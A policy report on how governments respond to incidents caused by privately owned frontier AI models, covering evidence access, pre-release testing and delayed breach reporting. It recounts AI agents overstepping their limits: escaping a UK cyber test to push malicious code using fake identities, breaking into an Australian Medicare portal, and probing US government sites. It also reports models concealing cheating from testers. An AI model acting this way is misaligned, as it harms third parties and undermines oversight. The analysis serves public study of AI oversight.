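# Private ownership of frontier AI models and government response to AI incidents

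## What does a government need in an AI incident, and who holds it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines the term the same way. A few private companies, called frontier developers, train and own these models. When a frontier model causes harm, a government may have to find out what happened, stop the harm and keep it from recurring. The developer owns most of what the government needs to do this.

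A trained model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access over a network. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Its weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, while customers send requests and receive answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a typical hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers reach it through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets other software query the model.

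The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. CNAS points out that anyone with enough skill can also remove the safety guardrails. In an intermediate arrangement, a developer installs a closed model in an environment that a government agency controls, such as a classified network.

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unauthorised action causes harm or a serious risk of it. US agencies have been slow to agree on their own definition. In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers) urged them to add one to the response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the cyber defence of federal civilian agencies. The proposed definition would distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI systems, and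 failures or misuse whose effects spread to critical infrastructure or national security.

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for super intelligence) as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

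The word "uninstructed" narrows the term considerably. If an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies count its actions as instructed. A government still has to respond when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, even though that is an AI incident in the broad sense but not a control incident as the agencies define it.

### What a responder needs

Incident response means detecting an incident, establishing the facts, containing the harm, restoring service and learning from what happened. Suppose an AI agent has sent a government website something it should not have. The website's operator can see what arrived, but to learn why the agent sent it, an investigator needs logs of the agent's instructions, the steps it took, the tools it used and the answers it got back.

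A government also needs to know the exact version of the model, which can be hard to establish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025, with three different capability scores. An investigator who tests the June release to explain something the March release did may learn very little. The model named in a request is also not always the one that answers. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) mentions that one published comparison left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Settings matter too, because developers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

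Logs and weights are of limited use without people who can interpret them, and Egan and colleagues see this as the main gap. They argue that the companies that build the models have the deepest knowledge of how they work, what they can do and where they are vulnerable.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the model. Containment can mean closing one account, cutting an agent's network access, or suspending the model for every customer. Someone who can do one of the first two often cannot suspend the model.

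The October practices cover much the same needs in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend that operators write policies for shutting agents down after unintended activity, control failures or tampering with monitors. Operators should also preserve the model's weights and its training, testing and deployment environments, as far as an investigation needs them. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors, logging and shutdown mechanism work.

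Each of these requests goes to the operator. The agencies assume, correctly, that they could not preserve the weights or pull the plug themselves.

The table below splits the agencies' "respond" stage in two because the party that holds the evidence may not be the one that can shut the system off. It shows the usual arrangement, which a contract or statute can change.

| Phase | What the responder needs | Hosted model | Model in a government-controlled environment | Open-weight model |
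|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limits on access, drills, a tested way to shut the model down | Developer, with the cloud company | Agency controls the network; developer knows the model | Each operator, for its own copy |
| Detect | Monitoring of the model's actions; alerts from affected systems | Developer or cloud company sees the model's side; a victim sees only its own systems | Agency and its contractors | Each operator; the developer cannot see copies that others run |
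| Establish the facts | Logs, exact version and settings, preserved environment, staff who understand the model | Developer holds nearly everything; a customer has its own requests and the answers | Agency holds the logs and the installed version; developer holds the training records and most of the expertise | Anyone can examine the weights; only the operator has logs, if it kept any |
| Contain | Power to suspend the model, an account or network access | Developer or cloud company, for all customers; a customer can only disconnect itself | Agency, for its own copy | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
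| Restore | A corrected model or tighter controls; proof that the monitors work | Developer | Agency decides on the restart; developer supplies any new version | Operator, or whoever is able to retrain the model |
| Learn and report | An account of the causes that outsiders can check | Developer, which shares what it chooses or what the law requires | Agency has its own records; causes in the training lie with the developer | Researchers can test the model but may never see the logs |

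For a hosted model, the developer holds nearly everything a government needs in an incident. Detection is a partial exception, because a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces public knowledge of recent incidents to independent researchers, AI firms, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. Outsiders who detect an incident can tell when it happened and which system was damaged, but they need the developer's logs to learn more.

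The arrangements in the other two columns also have drawbacks. An agency with its own installation can shut the model off and read its logs, but if the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, the agency must still ask the developer about it. Open weights let every investigator keep a copy of the model permanently, but because anyone can keep a copy, nobody can recall it.

The hosted column tilts even further toward the developer when a model is unreleased, because there are no paying customers to hold even a partial record of what it did. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how models spend months inside a company before the public sees them. The October practices mainly concern these models, as agents still in testing, often with reduced safeguards.

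### How few the owners are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its list of models that set a record on release, based on data from 1 September 2026, starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. The list tracks records separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models. OpenAI set 14 of the 23 records across both groups, Google set five and Anthropic set the other four.

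But models don't stay in the lead for long. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months.

Counting records makes the three companies look slightly stronger than they are, because a company keeps its old records after others have caught up. Google last set a record in November 2025. On 1 September 2026 its best model on the index scored 157.1, just below the 157.3 of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's best scored 162.5 and OpenAI's 161.7. Behind Moonshot and Google came Alibaba (156.4), xAI (156.2), DeepSeek and Meta (both 155.2), and further back Z.ai, Thinking Machines, MiniMax, NVIDIA and Mistral. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, Moonshot is four to five months behind the top. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order from Moonshot to Meta means little.

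Other measures give different sets of leading companies. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) used ratings from a public leaderboard on which people vote between models. In March 2026 it placed Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier, with xAI second. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led again on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

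Roughly speaking, three companies lead frontier AI development, and about ten more, several of them in China, are close behind. Even combined, that is a small number of companies for such a widely used technology.

A frontier developer also needs computing power. The usual figures come from Egan and colleagues, who estimated in November 2025 that the US had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power for AI and that the private sector owned almost 94 percent of the US total. Together, these shares imply that the US private sector owned about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. The figures are a year old, and the market is changing fast. Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to spend as much as $320 billion on AI in 2025.

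The 94 percent figure shows that the owners are private, but not how many there are. A thousand small data-centre firms could produce the same number. CNAS is a better source on concentration in this part of the industry. It finds meaningful concentration both in infrastructure (chips and data centres) and in the models themselves, and warns that deals among the main players may increase it.

### Few, private and hosted

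Frontier models have few owners, the owners are private, and they keep the models on their own servers or a partner's. People conflate these three facts because all three are currently true of the same companies. But each fact causes different difficulties, and a remedy for one may not solve the others.

The small number of frontier developers matters most before and after an incident. A government that dislikes one developer's terms has few alternatives, and suspending one model may disrupt a large share of users at once. CNAS worries that a provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's leverage over it. But having few developers also makes it easier for officials to warn all of them quickly. CNAS expects a more scattered market to make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. During an incident, the number of developers hardly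 matters, because the responder is dealing with the company that runs the model, and the others would not have the logs.

When a frontier AI model is privately owned, a government needs consent, a contract or a legal power to get what it needs in an incident, whereas it might simply give an order to one of its own laboratories. "Private" here means outside government, so it includes publicly traded companies. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a successful sale would not change who holds the weights and the logs.

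Whoever hosts a model holds the evidence about an incident and the ability to shut the model down. This would cause problems even under public ownership. If one ministry hosted a model for all the others, an agency with a problem would still have to ask that ministry for the logs, though the two would at least share a chain of command.

Existing models fall into several of these combinations. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, as open-weight. OpenAI is privately owned and one of the leading three companies, but it cannot shut down every copy of the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max is available only through an API, so a US agency would face the hosting problem while dealing with a foreign company and the foreign government behind it.

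Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". They argue that the government has the mandate to protect national security, while the private sector has the technical expertise. They contrast this with nuclear technology, which government laboratories such as Los Alamos developed, and with the early internet, which grew out of Pentagon-funded research. In their view, companies have neither the incentive nor the legal authority to manage national security risks on the public's behalf, so the government has to build its own ability to understand AI, adjust policy quickly and respond to incidents.

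The work that proposes this thesis also qualifies its account of who knows what. Both sides have expertise: since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models for nuclear risks, because the government knows things about nuclear weapons that an AI company does not. In an incident the imbalance has a more material cause, because the government may have no material to analyse, even if its analysts are excellent.

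The phrase "private ownership" also covers three separate conditions: there are few frontier developers, they are private companies, and they host the models on their own servers. This makes it hard to see which condition a given reform would change. Mandatory reporting, for example, addresses private ownership but leaves the logs on the company's servers.

### Customer, injured party, public authority

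In an AI incident, a government can deal with a frontier model in any of three roles, and its rights differ by role.

As a customer, an agency buys the use of a model. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts for national security work. An agency's contract determines what it can see and stop, though the agency can also disconnect itself from the model.

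A government can also be the injured party when no contract is involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. Between May and August 2026, it instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the incident itself.

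The harm was slight, but the incident shows how evidence can be split between a government and an AI developer. The department's servers would have received twenty odd-looking applications, but the reason for them was in Anthropic's test records. An injured government agency is in much the same position as a private company that an AI agent has broken into. It can examine its own systems and may have a claim for damages.

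A government can investigate a company and, where the law allows, compel it to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* mentions the investigation while making the opposite complaint to CNAS's. It says that nobody has settled which agency judges whether AI companies keep their commitments, or by what thresholds, and that the executive can impose heavy sanctions with little justification. This is a useful corrective to the idea that the state is helpless, although the power to punish a company does not give the government access to the company's logs.

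Congress could define the public authority's powers more clearly. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reported signs that large majorities might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress and "kill switches", which are both still proposals.

One event can put a government in all three roles at once, and the roles can conflict. As a customer, the government wants to keep a service running, but as an investigator it may want to suspend it. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design the reporting process, although his department buys AI companies' products.

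## What can governments see of a model before anything goes wrong?

Investigators have a head start in an incident if they already know what a model can do and how it tends to misbehave. To try to learn this, two government bodies test frontier models, often before public release: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its agreements with developers predate the change.

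### Access by consent

Both bodies get unreleased models because developers agree to provide them. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier lab now takes part, although Meta was not among these five companies. No Chinese company was among them either, but CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission.

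Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if it didn't refuse dangerous requests. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

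NIST's announcement does not mention any right to the weights or to records of what customers do with a model, or any right to block a release. It describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. For an incident responder, the lack of customer records is probably the most serious gap, because only logs can show whether a model broke into a network, while tests show whether it is able to.

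President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

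Agencies finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

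The secrecy has drawn complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Developers do not fund these centres, and many of the centres' staff already do classified work.

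UK AISI has a similar arrangement. It describes itself as a trusted testing partner that can switch off the filters developers use to block cyber misuse. Its testers read the reasoning that models write out as they work. It has continued to work with staff at Anthropic and OpenAI after finding problems.

### What the tests have found

The most detailed public example of what such access reveals is a test that went wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. In each run an AI agent had to break into the simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers deliberately gave the agents live internet access, to let them download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' cyber filters.

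On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. An agent had gone outside the exercise and was trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. A human reviewer refused it. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Its staff then reviewed the transcripts and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest on 25 July, but no resulting harm.

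Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of Sol's 35.

These numbers do not measure how often agents misbehave. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so the runs influenced one another. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. UK AISI doubts that the error fully explains the behaviour, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

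The agents' instructions could also have been clearer. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as off limits. But nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet for anything else, or not to deceive people. UK AISI says it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such explicit instructions.

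UK AISI could stop the agents and reconstruct what happened because it had run them itself. Few agencies investigating a hosted model could do the same. Even so, the activity went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. UK AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so it caught the activity through general security monitoring.

On 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models in simulations, where agents could not reach real targets. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the eventual victim relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked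 for the attack, and the targets were out of scope.

Astra had looked better in OpenAI's own tests. In Astra's system card, the developer's report on a model's testing, OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

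Both results may be right, since a model can behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in a cyber exercise with the filters off. But anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to overstep less often than Sol, and in UK AISI's simulations Astra overstepped more than four times as often. This is a good argument for outside testing, even when the developer has tested far more tasks than outsiders can.

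### What testers cannot see

Government testers also cannot assume their own results are accurate. UK AISI has checked models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and found that every model tried to cheat. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. Testers who can read a model's reasoning therefore still need to watch what the model does.

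Test networks are also easier targets than real ones. UK AISI notes that its test networks have lacked active defenders, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so it could not say whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Governments have the most difficulty learning about models that companies use only internally. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but developers decide which ones to submit and when. Nolan reports that under the August framework, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, a company's staff and agents may have used a model for months.

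A lot can happen in that time. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI researchers traced July's Hugging Face break-in to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had been struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial results and divided up the work. A 30-day review of a launch-ready model would probably have started too late to catch this.

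An earlier review might also have missed it. If CAISI had tested one agent running the same model on a simulated network in May, it would have learned what that agent could do, but not how many agents OpenAI was running, what they had access to, or that they shared a place to leave messages.

Under the framework's reported terms, the submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the 30-day review, and the company would have to limit its employees' access to it. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's staff could not freely use their own model while officials examined it. That would give the government some control over internal use, but only for the last month before release.

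### CAISI's resources

CAISI has to do all this with $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the center "tiny", says this is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. CNAS has proposed 100 staff and $59.2 million a year for CAISI, nearly six times its present funding. That would still be about a quarter less than UK AISI's budget, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

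CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. No statute guarantees CAISI's continued existence, although some members of Congress have drafted bills that would.

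In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, the US AI testing agency, to the White House, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hoped the move would bring CAISI more prominence and money.

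The critics' fear is hard to check because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why. A larger budget would let CAISI run more tests, but the public would learn nothing from them unless CAISI resumed publishing.

### Who appoints the examiner?

Several newer arrangements give private examiners a similar role. Much depends on who appoints them, who sees their findings, and what happens if they find a problem.

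In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. ANI reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could in principle see what government testers miss, because they would be present while a company was still using a model internally. But companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their assessments, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé also published as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. An evaluator who finds something alarming may be able to report it only to the company.

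The one-page White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the signatories committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by the company's board. They also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

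An outside audit that reaches the board is worth having because directors who have read a bad report cannot easily claim ignorance later. The government's role is much less clear. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew what authority the official in charge would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

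State legislatures have tried to write outside examination into law. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits. A yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, because the developer may replace an audited model twice before the next audit.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 would give the state a say in who may examine AI models, which it lacks under the accord. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify models. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court, and a developer that failed certification would have lost that protection. But a developer would still have chosen its own examiner from those available, and an examiner that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

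Developers have some leverage over CAISI and UK AISI too, because both bodies depend on developers for access to unreleased models, though not for income.

### Does voluntary access hold up?

The companies argue that voluntary cooperation gives the government more access, and sooner, than a law would. Five competitors now let CAISI test their models, though no statute requires it. They provide versions without safeguards, which a cautious lawyer would probably advise against if a regulator could use the results to punish the company. NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, whereas a statute can take years to amend. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to share a model worth billions of dollars.

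Voluntary access has continued despite some conflict between governments and developers. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. Two months later, CAISI had a renegotiated agreement with Anthropic. UK AISI published embarrassing findings about Anthropic and OpenAI, and says it is still working closely with them.

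None of these cases put a company under much pressure to withhold a model, though. The July findings concerned configurations that customers could not buy, and UK AISI took some of the blame. A company would face more pressure if a test result threatened to delay a major launch, or arrived just before a share sale like the one Anthropic is planning. It could then submit the model late, restrict what testers may do with it, or decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, and says participants may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

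Competition makes declining a voluntary review more attractive. If a leading model stays in front for about three months, a 30-day review of the finished model could use up a third of its lead, while a rival that skipped the review would lose no time. Each company might accept the delay if it knew the others would too, but under a voluntary framework it can't be sure they will.

Congress could require a minimum level of evaluation and leave anything beyond it to voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Developers could continue to cooperate with CAISI beyond what the law required, but they could no longer withhold a covered model from evaluation because they expected it to do badly.

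The public currently cannot know whether a developer has done so. The earlier CAISI agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, and the August framework has not been published. If CAISI says nothing about a newly released model, the model may have passed its tests, or CAISI may never have received it.

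## How does a government learn that an incident has happened?

A government can learn from tests what a model is able to do, but someone still has to notice an incident the model causes and report it. In two of the best-documented cases of 2026, both involving OpenAI, government agencies learned of the incidents about three months late, from the developer or outside researchers.

### The Medicare portal

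In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent was asked to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November.

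Researchers use the Medicare web portal to look up aggregate figures. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked an OpenAI agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. It read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login credentials.

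OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident when it happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it began reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the incident. It then waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

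OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42am Australian time on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June. It went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The company had better contacts. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

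The government then added its own delays. Services Australia's security team found the email a day and a half later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the claim on Monday. By Tuesday, 15 September, it had confirmed the flaw and rated the impact "low". That evening it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. At least 89 days had passed since OpenAI's agent first got in, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

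The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. A ministerial staffer had asked the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, whether he had brought in the institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. The staffer suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

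Officials also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents overseas and promised to publish others within days once they were ready. McDonald planned to ask the company not to publish anything about Medicare unless both sides agreed. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York.

### What OpenAI told parliament

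On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. He said staff had misjudged which inbox to use because they saw the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as promising to notify victims in future "even if we don't fully understand the situation".

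Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a more serious problem than the late notice. Services Australia held the server that the agent had entered, and its staff could check the logs once they knew what to look for, but apparently nothing in the logs had led anyone to investigate before then.

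No agency could match the scale of OpenAI's search, even if it had the data. The company told the committee that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Australia has to rely on both companies' accounts of the results, because they hold the transcripts.

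The account of what else OpenAI's agents did in Australia has changed. On 24 September Marles described their contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. The documents tabled in November added the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. A first notice may therefore be badly incomplete, so there is a case for requiring follow-up reports as well as a fast first notice.

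On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour here means actions that the people running the model did not intend. Another recommendation suggests protecting companies that report promptly, on the model of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.

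A third recommendation asks departments to consider a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. A company might hesitate to report an incident that could become evidence against it, so the protections for early reporting would need to be clear. The government plans to put its AI legislation before parliament in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. Until the legislation passes, companies can choose whether to tell the government about an incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

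OpenAI is not expected to face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime, even though the prime minister had announced the breach himself.

### The American websites

A similar case emerged in the United States on 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways over the summer. In one incident, an agent used login credentials it had found online to get information from the Census Bureau. In another, agents posted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. All of this information was public, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity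 on US govt websites*. OpenAI said that none of the incidents was a breach and that it had notified the agencies in the preceding weeks.

The SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information. The Commerce Department confirmed that the census data was public. Chicago said OpenAI had told it about an agent that had taken public information from a city website. None of the three said in its reply that it had detected the agents independently.

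Outsiders had found a third federal case, at the Education Department, which OpenAI was still investigating. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, and at several other organisations had been searching two public collections of web traffic, one of them a Portuguese web archive. Agents had used the archive to send requests and retrieve data, leaving copies that anyone could inspect.

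Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's civil rights data site on 17 June. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed. They matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, from a published set of web research tasks. The researchers concluded that the agents were probably being graded on finding obscure facts, and that nobody had asked them to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI.

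Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the requests. The department replied that it had seen no impact on its services. The lack of impact may explain why it had noticed nothing, since a failed attempt among a large number of requests for public data can look like ordinary automated traffic.

Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive methods, short of hacking, on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. They found no case in this data of agents obtaining non-public information.

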